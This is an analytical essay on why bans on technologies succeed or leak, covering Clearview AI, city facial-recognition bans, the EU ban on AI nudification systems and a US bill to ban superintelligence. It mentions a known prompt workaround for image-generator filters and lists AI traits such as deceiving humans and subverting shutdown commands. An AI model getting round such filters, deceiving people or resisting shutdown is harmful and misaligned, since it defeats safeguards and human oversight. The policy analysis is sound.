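Regulators easily detected the breach, because *The New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020 and the company advertises the size of its database, but they have difficulty collecting the fines. A regulator with an unpaid fine would normally ask a court to freeze the company's bank account or seize its property, but Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there. The GDPR requires a foreign company in its position to appoint a representative in the EU, who could at least receive legal documents, but Clearview has not appointed one.

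The regulator could take its claim to an American court, but US state laws on foreign judgments generally exclude fines and other penalties. They do not exclude compensation, so Europeans who won damages from Clearview might have more success collecting than their regulators, if they could convince the American court that the European court had jurisdiction. In 2025 one of Italy's data protection commissioners was working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) just to notify Clearview officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

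The expected penalty for a company abroad therefore depends on the chance of collecting the fine. If European regulators had a 1% chance of collecting €100 million, the expected penalty would be €1 million. CPO Magazine cites rough estimates that put Clearview's annual revenue at about $1 million to $5 million. Even at the top of that range, Clearview would take about twenty years to earn the full amount, so raising the fines further would add almost nothing to the threat. The AI Act's ban on scraping faces has higher maximum fines but the same weakness.

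An order to delete data could hurt Clearview much more. The company has argued that it holds too many images to pick out those of Europeans. If that is true, it could obey a European order only by deleting far more than Europeans' images. Clearview has also argued that such an order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This may be one reason it has fought the British decision in court while ignoring larger fines elsewhere.

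### The British case

The British dispute is about whether UK data protection law covers Clearview. The law applies to a company abroad if its data processing relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled for Clearview because the company served only police, national security agencies and their contractors outside the UK and the EU, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains.

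A higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed that ruling in October 2025. It found that Clearview's processing does relate to monitoring and that working for foreign governments does not exempt the company from British law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview then got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on October 19–21, 2026. As of early December, no ruling is known.

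Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes three questions before the court. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behavior, in which case the appeal fails. If it doesn't, the judges must decide whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether it escapes the law because those customers are foreign states. The charity Privacy International, which intervened on the ICO's side, argues that only governments can claim that protection, not the companies that work for them.

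Even if the ICO won, the lower tribunal would still have to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified, more than four years after the ICO issued them. The ICO would then face the same problem collecting the fine as the Italian and Greek regulators.

### Customers, directors and payments

Regulators can more easily reach the people who would use or pay for the service. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach* reports that the Dutch authority warned that Dutch organizations may not lawfully use Clearview. Sweden's regulator had already fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using it. A police force has funds and offices in the regulator's own country, so it can't ignore a fine the way Clearview can.

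If Clearview really has no customers in the EU, this part of the law has worked, because a European vendor that obeys the GDPR does not lose European police contracts to Clearview's larger database. It may still lose contracts elsewhere. The law has also failed to protect Europeans' privacy, which was its purpose, because their faces remain in the database, where police in other countries can search them.

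Directors are harder for regulators to penalize than customers, but they have more to lose than the company does. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. Its chairman said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that directors are already liable if they know about a violation, have the power to stop it and choose not to.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austria's data protection authority had found the company's conduct illegal in 2023 but did not fine it. The GDPR allows member states to add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for certain violations. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) mentions possible jail time. Criminal prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures that a data protection authority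 cannot, so executives would run a risk by traveling anywhere in the EU, though they would lose little besides those trips by staying in the United States. No charges are publicly known as of December 2026.

A third option is to block payments to the provider. In 2006, the United States Congress required banks and card networks to block payments to illegal foreign gambling websites. This works when the customers live in the country that imposes the ban. But Clearview's main customers are American agencies that can pay an American company through American banks, so European regulators cannot block the payments.

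Clearview faces much more legal risk in the United States. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect faceprints and lets individuals sue. To settle one such lawsuit in 2022, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. A separate class action settlement would have given the people in its photos a stake in the company instead of cash. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected that deal, partly because of its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Clearview's largest potential US liability is therefore still unresolved.

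A government can act even faster against a company on its own territory. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore full access until July 1.

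### Police who ask the next town

San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. By the end of 2020 about 18 cities had banned police use, and five more followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Supporters of the bans cited evidence that the software makes more mistakes with people of color, and the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit.

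These are use prohibitions that bind one city's employees. They do not stop a vendor from selling the software to the county sheriff or the police in the next suburb. When MacMillan (2024) reviewed police documents for *The Washington Post*, he found that officers in two of the largest cities with bans had borrowed the capability from their neighbors:

| | San Francisco | Austin, Texas |
|---|---|---|
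| Start of the ban | 2019 | 2020 |
| Known cases | At least 5 requests | At least 13 sets of results |
| Who ran the searches | Regional police centers and, in one case, a nearby city's police | Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away |
| Outcome | No matches | Apparent matches in some cases |

Leander had a contract with Clearview. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked Leander for a search at least six times, and Leander officers sent results in at least seven other cases without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and his name spread among Austin's detectives. An Austin officer replied to one set of photos, "That's him! Thank you very much", and prosecutors later charged the man in the pictures with aggravated assault.

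Eighteen known cases in two large cities over several years is not many. A detective who has to ask another department for a favor will probably search less often than one with the software on his desk, so the bans may have prevented far more searches than they let through. But these are only the cases that turned up in emails or that the police reported themselves. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell a defendant that police used the software to identify him.

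San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, described a method that would leave even less evidence. He said the city's police sent "be on the lookout" fliers to other agencies, which could run the photos through facial recognition on their own initiative and send back a name. The police department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the head of a regional center that sends leads to local police said another agency's policy would not stop his analysts from sharing a murder suspect's name.

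### Bans that cover borrowed results

Some cities foresaw that police could get around a ban through other agencies. Pittsburgh council member Ricky Burgess warned in 2020 that the city's ban was "simply for window dressing", because local police could keep using the technology through the state of Pennsylvania. The bans in Boston, Northampton and Easthampton, all in Massachusetts, let police use results from other agencies, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021).

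Austin's council tried to close the gap by prohibiting city employees from using facial recognition or any "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. All 13 known cases came after that rule took effect. The police department told MacMillan that nobody had authorized the searches and that it would look into them. San Francisco's police admitted that their five requests broke the city's ban, but the city imposed no consequences on the department.

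So the wording made clear what was illegal but did not prevent it. The expected penalty was close to zero, because the only people likely to notice a breach worked for the department that had committed it. A city could do more by requiring police to record the source of every identification and disclose it to the defense, since a defendant has a strong reason to look for a breach.

Police can also get facial recognition alerts from private groups. New Orleans repealed its ban in 2022 and allowed limited searches instead. In 2025, *The Washington Post* revealed that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras. Shortly before the story appeared, the department said it would suspend the practice, according to The Marshall Project (2025). But Stanley (2026), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, reports in *New Orleans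 Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the program was still running in April 2026, in violation of city law.

### The order against Rite Aid

A ban on a single company is easier to supervise, because the regulator knows whose stores and computers to inspect. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in Black and Asian neighborhoods. In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years.

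The FTC's order left rival pharmacies free to use the same technology, so it created a competitive disadvantage instead of removing one. But it also served as a warning to them, because the FTC relied on a general law against unfair business practices that it could also use against another retailer that made the same mistakes.

Rite Aid also had to delete the photos it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell other companies that had received the photos to do the same. This requirement is meant to stop a company from continuing to benefit from data it should never have used. The FTC can partly check compliance by inspecting servers, reading contracts and demanding written confirmation that the files are gone, with penalties for lying.

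It cannot prove that no copy survives elsewhere. Checking whether a supplier used the photos to improve its own software is even harder, because a trained model does not contain a list of its training images. Statistical tests can sometimes suggest that a model was trained on a particular image, but a negative result does not rule it out. Rite Aid had bought its systems from outside vendors, and the duty to delete would not cover a matching model that a vendor had trained earlier on other people's faces. In practice, the order never ran its full term, since Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last stores in October 2025.

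### What the bans did to suppliers

In December 2018, before any city had banned facial recognition, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in a blog post of a "race to the bottom" that would force companies to choose between social responsibility and market success. He called for a law setting minimum standards for all of them. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year to give Congress time to pass rules, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law existed. Congress passed no such law, and in 2021 Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely.

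City bans may have added to the pressure on these companies, but they can't explain much of it directly, since most American police departments could still buy the software. All three also had large businesses elsewhere and probably gave up little revenue. Clearview and other specialists depended on police customers and stayed in the market. Smith had warned that if every responsible company left, the market would go to less careful ones.

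Within a city that bans police use, no vendor can lawfully sell to the police, so a cautious supplier loses nothing there by holding back. Borrowed searches weaken even this limited protection, because Leander's subscription also served Austin. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told customers that the company would restrict the export of results, partly because sharing hurt its business. A department that can borrow searches does not need to buy them. The Leander officer got around the restriction by copying and pasting the pictures into emails.

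The bans also stopped spreading. No city passed one in 2022 or 2023, and *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, from the local news site 48 Hills, argues that a 2024 ballot measure expanding police powers has left San Francisco's ban ineffective. Vendors can still compete for police departments' business, and some may accept data instead of money. In 2025 at least one city was considering giving software companies millions of jail booking photos in exchange for free facial recognition.

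## The EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

The prohibition that the EU added to Article 5 of the AI Act in July 2026 comes closer to a capability ban than anything else in that article. Since December 2, 2026, a company may not supply an AI system in the EU that makes realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, if the company intended that result or failed to guard against it. A developer of a general image generator can therefore break the law without advertising the banned use. Most of the original prohibitions in Article 5 also cover supply, but several apply only if the provider offers the system for the banned purpose. City bans on facial recognition forbid certain uses but leave the software on sale.

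### From the Grok scandal to the Digital Omnibus

Software that undresses people in photographs, often called a nudifier, had been spreading for years. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a typical service that requires only an email address to sign up, offers the first few pictures free, and turns an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude.

But Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, drew the most attention. In early 2026 its users generated huge numbers of sexualized images of people, including children, without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. The European Commission, the British regulators ICO and Ofcom, and Ireland's data protection authority each opened a formal investigation,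 according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. They had to rely on laws about content, privacy and transparency, because no single EU law specifically prohibited nudification, as Euronews (2026) explains.

Lawmakers could add the ban to an existing bill. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. The proposal contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A group of 57 members of the European Parliament pressed for one, and Spain proposed one to the other governments. Belgium supported Spain's aim in comments to the Council of the EU but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package.

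The Parliament's centre-right and centre-left agreed on a text on March 11, 2026, as The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports, and the governments adopted their own version two days later. The Parliament and the governments reached a provisional deal in early May. In June the Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. It entered into force on July 27, and companies had until December 2 to adapt their products.

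This was very fast by EU standards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticizes lawmakers for rushing the ban and using the wrong process, since the AI Act already provides for regular reviews of its prohibitions. But most member states had seen no need for new bans in the first such review, so the regular process might have taken years.

### Which images count

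The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5. Point (ba) concerns intimate images of identifiable people, and point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexually explicit activity. Intimate parts, as listed in the regulation's introductory recitals, include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. Material counts as realistic if it depicts the person's face, voice or body believably, even if the setting is absurd or the body looks nothing like the person's own. The ban does not cover cartoons or invented people.

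Point (ba) also excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity. This is a large exclusion, because many of the Grok images put women in bikinis or underwear. A company can obey point (ba) and still let users make pictures that humiliate the people in them, though other laws may apply.

The ban does not apply if the person gave "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular use of AI. Posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI-generated one. With consent, a company may offer a virtual fitting room or a medical simulation that shows intimate parts. Doctors may also use such images to treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

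Paragraph (1b) also excludes from the ban some edits to pictures that are already intimate. Changing the background, adding a caption or increasing the contrast is not banned, because it exposes nothing more. Removing a remaining piece of clothing or changing the sexual act is banned.

The rule on child sexual abuse material is stricter. Consent is irrelevant, the child need not be identifiable or even exist, and the exclusion for harmless edits does not apply. The only exceptions are those that national law already recognizes, such as police investigations. The recitals also mention testing whether a system complies with the ban, an exception developers need because they cannot show that a filter works without trying to defeat it.

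### When a provider or user breaks the ban

A system that can make such images is not automatically illegal. Paragraph (1a) prohibits supplying it in two cases. In the first, making them is the system's intended purpose. In the second, the provider had some other purpose, but all of the following are true:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". One freak result that nobody can repeat would not count.
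2. A user can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the images and correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

The recitals give examples of safeguards. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, block certain prompts, scan each image before the user sees it, or suspend abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The developer must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

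The recitals also state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The law therefore allows a model to be capable of making a sexual image of a real person, but prohibits supplying that ability without safeguards. Compliance depends on how well the provider controls the capability, which avoids much of the difficulty of removing it from a general-purpose model.

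Deployers, who use a system professionally, break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A furniture shop that makes its advertisements with an unfiltered generator doesn't break the ban, even if it produces a nude by accident. A deployer who bypasses a generator's strong safeguards to make the prohibited material does.

The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so Stanciuc goes too far in writing that anyone who uses an app to make sexual images without consent is covered. For example, the Act does not reach a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photo at home. Such cases are left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027, but it does not require them to punish someone who makes one and keeps it private.

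### The test applied to three products

| Product | Intended for such images? | Foreseeable without major changes? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nudifier | Yes | Not needed | Banned, unless it reliably obtains consent |
| General generator with filters | No | Often | Legal if the filters are good enough and the provider fixes known gaps |
| Open-weight image model as released | Usually not | Depends on the model | Unclear |
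| The same model after a user fine-tunes it for nudes and publishes it | Yes | Not needed | Banned, and the user is responsible |

The nudifier is the easy case, although an operator might claim that its customers have permission. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes one critic, Semenzin, who wanted whoever creates or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims would not have to prove its absence. The recitals go some way towards this by calling for systems designed to make intimate images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box that the customer ticks would hardly meet that standard, since it records nothing from the person in the picture.

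General-purpose image generators from OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a real person naked, but Köver notes that users can get around these filters. One successful trick does not prove a breach, because the outcome must be reproducible and no filter stops everything. A trick that circulates online for weeks while the provider does nothing is much stronger evidence. Grok's users found that asking for a "transparent bikini" could work where a request for nudity failed, and a provider that knows about such a workaround has to respond.

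The ban reduces the competitive disadvantage of restraint most among companies with general-purpose generators. A company that refuses to make sexual images without consent no longer competes in the EU with rivals that can legally make them. Because the recitals refer to the state of the art, better filters at one company can also raise the standard for the others. But the disadvantage was probably already small. OpenAI and Google had accepted the loss of these customers before the ban, and the scandal brought X several investigations at once.

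Stable Diffusion and other open-weight models run on the user's own computer, where the developer can't block prompts or suspend accounts. According to the recitals, which mention open-source releases, corrective measures need only be reasonable for the way the provider released the system. Before release, a developer could still remove nudes from the training data or train the model to refuse.

The meaning of "significant technical modification" is less clear. Some open models come with a separate program that checks each picture, and a user may be able to switch it off by changing a line of code. If that change is not significant, the developer needs safeguards inside the model itself. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, looks more significant, but people with little expertise can do it with free software. They can also download a small add-on file that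 someone else has trained. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model or add-on file offered for download on its own, because the ban applies to AI systems, and a model normally becomes part of a system only once someone adds software such as a user interface.

According to Köver, someone who deliberately alters an open model, such as by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. This protects the original developer from liability for everything others do with the model. It also leaves regulators looking for thousands of anonymous hobbyists instead of a few companies.

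The Commission published draft guidelines on December 2, the day the ban took effect, and will accept comments until January 8, 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft explains how the two prohibitions apply and supplements the general guidelines on Article 5. Neither set of guidelines binds the courts. Providers already have to comply with a test whose official interpretation may still change.

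### The market before the ban

The news site Indicator studied 85 nudifier websites in 2025. Together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over six months and may have earned up to $36 million a year, though the revenue figure is a rough estimate. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of the sites, and 54 let customers log in with a Google account. These connections were easy to observe, and they show that large companies could have made the business much harder to run.

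Customers also reach nudifiers through Telegram and app stores. In 2024 *Wired* counted at least 50 bots on the messaging service Telegram that claimed to make explicit images, with over 4 million monthly users combined. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress people in images, although both stores prohibit such apps. The Commission now says app stores are often the main way people reach nudifiers.

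In late September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or similar material (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). They found results connecting 50 members with such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which show a person's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier. Gateway sites don't generate images themselves, so the wording of the ban may not cover them. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to include these sites. Their figures cannot measure how common the abuse is among ordinary people, because politicians are unusually visible and the researchers searched only for names.

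The software behind the websites is often free. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, July 2026) describes an audit of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, some of which anyone can run in a web browser. The nonprofit AI Forensics prompted the nine most popular image-editing tools to keep a woman's face and pose but make her topless. Seven did so without any trick wording. Only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation.

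Under the new test, an image that a plain request can produce is foreseeable and reproducible, and it needs no technical modification. A tool that still produced such images and had no safeguards would probably be illegal to supply in the EU. It is less clear whether the provider would be Hugging Face or the person who uploaded the tool. Removing the tool would also leave its model on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

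### How much may leak

The ban had applied for only three days by December 5, 2026, so there is no evidence yet of whether it works. Earlier evidence suggests that much of the activity could continue despite the ban, because many nudifiers are small sites with anonymous or offshore owners. The Clearview case showed how hard it is to collect a European fine from a company abroad. Because small companies face the lower of the Act's two maximum fines, a nudifier with yearly sales of €5 million could be fined at most €350,000 (7% of its sales), even if regulators were certain to catch it.

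Nudifiers have a weakness that Clearview lacks, because they need customers in Europe to find and pay them. On the first day, the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps. Shultz and colleagues would go further and give app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars a duty to check whom they serve. Their results also show the limits of removing sites one at a time. Google searches for ten members of the Parliament still returned results from CFAKE, a deepfake site, almost four months after authorities seized it in June.

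The Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots like Grok, while national authorities supervise small nudifiers built on someone else's open model. Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the AI Act, according to Köver, but that work covers far more than nudifiers. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

A person who runs an open model at home needs no app store, host or payment company, so this form of leakage is the hardest to stop. Running a model at home takes more effort than visiting a website, so the ban could still prevent many images if it deterred casual users. Someone determined to make an image of a particular person will probably manage it.

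Leakage mostly harms the people in the pictures and should do little damage to the companies that comply. In the earlier two-developer example, a provider outside the ban took 30% of the compliant developers' earnings. By contrast, if Indicator's estimate is roughly right, the 85 nudifier websites together earned a tiny fraction of what a leading AI developer does, and most leading developers never sought the business. They therefore have little reason to lobby for repeal just because offshore sites survive.

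### Banning the tool or punishing the image

The United Kingdom first targeted the images rather than the AI systems that make them. In 2023 it criminalised sharing an intimate deepfake without consent, but not making one. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* traces this choice to the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, and to the view that the harm came from publication or the fear of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in the part headed *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, later made it an offence to intentionally create such an image of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented.

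Since June 29, 2026, the UK has also punished people who make or supply the tool, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The offence differs from the EU ban in several ways:

| | EU ban | UK offence |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems | Any "thing", including a program, electronic information or a service |
| How it treats a tool with other uses | Asks whether the images are foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate | Asks whether a reasonable person would think it was made or supplied for such images |
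| Role of safeguards | Their absence is part of the breach | The accused can escape conviction by proving "all reasonable steps" |
| Maximum penalty | Fines | Three years in prison, a fine or both |

The British definition deals better with open models, because a file of model weights is plainly information in electronic form. The offence also covers making or adapting a tool, even if the maker never supplies it to anyone. Directors and managers who consent to their company's offence are also guilty, which lets prosecutors charge individuals when the company has no money. But the reasonable-person test may let a careless general-purpose developer escape liability, since few people would say that a chatbot like Grok exists to make nudes. A host is not guilty if it did not know what a user had stored and removed the material promptly once it knew.

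The United States has concentrated on publication. A 2025 federal law makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, whereas the EU has no fixed deadline. Some states have acted against the businesses behind the images. California lets victims sue companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service, and presumes that a supplier is knowingly helping if it keeps serving one for 30 days after receiving evidence. New York prosecutors have seized domains.

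Punishing offenders for individual images is precise, because a court can look at the picture and ask whether the person agreed to it, and it leaves general-purpose developers alone. But someone first has to discover the image, and Shultz and colleagues point out that this falls mostly to victims and that offenders are often hard to identify. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the ban, defended the ban on these grounds in Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. He said victims had too long been "left to seek a remedy" and the EU was now "stopping it at source".

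A tool ban also changes competition in a way that a law against images does not. If only the user commits a crime, a developer with weak filters can keep attracting customers whom more careful rivals turn away. But image laws are still necessary, because the tool ban does not cover private users and cannot recall a model they have already downloaded.

### How good a safeguard has to be

The main weakness of the EU test is that the law does not define "reasonable and adequate". Suppose users of an image generator try 10 million times a month to make banned images, and its filters stop 99.9% of the attempts. The other 0.1% produce 10,000 images a month. The provider could argue that it has made such images sufficiently unlikely, as the recitals require, while a regulator could reply that the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" them. The law does not specify an acceptable failure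 rate, how many attempts a proper test should include, or how skilled the person making them should be. The proposed PFAS ban, by contrast, sets limits in parts per billion.

This uncertainty could hurt small developers more than large ones. A large developer can afford to test constantly and discuss the results with the AI Office. A small one may spend too much on filters, block harmless art and medical images, or stay out of the market. If authorities are lenient, the standard could also fall, and a developer that invested in strong filters would again compete with rivals that had not.

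There is still a good case for leaving the standard open. A law that listed particular filters would soon be out of date, and a company could install them all while ignoring a workaround that all its users knew. Whether a system met a numerical limit would depend heavily on the testers' prompts, and developers could train their systems to pass the official test. Because the requirement refers to the state of the art, it can become stricter without another law.

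Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, argued for a similar approach on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch while the law was under negotiation. They wanted liability to apply only to systems without adequate safeguards. They also wanted those safeguards to be monitored continuously, and they opposed rules strict enough to endanger open-source development. Köver reports the group's concern that making open-source developers liable for every misuse would leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

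Regulators could make the standard more predictable without fixing it in law. They could publish how they test generators, the failure rates they find and the reasons for their first decisions, while keeping some test prompts secret. Sexual images suit this kind of testing because an inspector can recognize a banned result on sight and repeat the request as often as necessary.

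## The US bill to ban artificial superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw a technology that nobody has seen yet, unlike fake nudes, which an inspector can recognize on sight. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

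The EU's rule on sexual images lets a company keep a dangerous capability that it controls well, but the American bill would forbid the capability itself, even in a system that its developer never releases.

### What the bill would forbid

A system could count as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

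The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first used a broader definition. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that only match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models arguably met that standard already. The newer wording is narrower but still hard to apply, because the result depends on whether the examiner compares a system with an average adult or with the best expert, and on how the examiner counts tasks. A list with ten kinds of programming and one entry for nursing would give a very different result from a list with one kind of programming and ten medical specialties.

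The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these traits. Five of them, as Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe them, are the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
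- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to resist being switched off. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promised a ban on systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

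Under the bill, a single prohibited trait would make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, inside or outside a company. The word "possess" could cover a person who downloads an open-weight model, and "fund" could cover an investor. The EU's ban on sexual images, by contrast, does not apply to private users.

A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which it identifies by a proxy, the use of at least 10^25 computing operations in training. By most estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release.

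People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Executives can't write off a prison sentence as a business expense, and American prosecutors can reach American developers far more easily than European regulators can reach Clearview. The bill could therefore remove most of the competitive disadvantage of restraint among US companies, provided that prosecutors could prove which systems had the traits.

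### Can today's models speed up AI research?

The best public evidence on the first trait comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

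METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

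This measures how fast the models improved, not how much of the improvement AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, that share means AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Applying the same share to METR's low and high figures gives 1.2 and 2.6 times.

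METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Whether late-2026 models have the trait therefore depends on how a court reads the phrase "automate or greatly accelerate":

| Possible reading | Evidence from Anthropic | Do the models have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
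| AI can do the whole research process without people | No highly significant autonomous work on the key parts | No |
| AI can do some of the work without people | Claude writes much of the company's code | Yes |
| AI makes progress at least twice as fast | About 1.8 times, plausibly 1.2 to 2.6 | Too close to tell |
| AI makes progress noticeably faster | The same estimate | Probably |

Anthropic's own figures don't settle the matter. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of the same report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two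 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

Surveys of staff are no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its employees provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's internal warning line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

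These measurements would be weak evidence in a criminal trial, where a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The bill bans a system, but the measurements cover a whole company with many models, tools and skilled researchers. The same model might double the pace of research at Anthropic and do little for a university group with few chips. The measurements also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative and called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A federal department could demand such records, but it would still have to decide how much acceleration was too much.

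Congress might not have long to decide. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI development from accelerating further over the next year.

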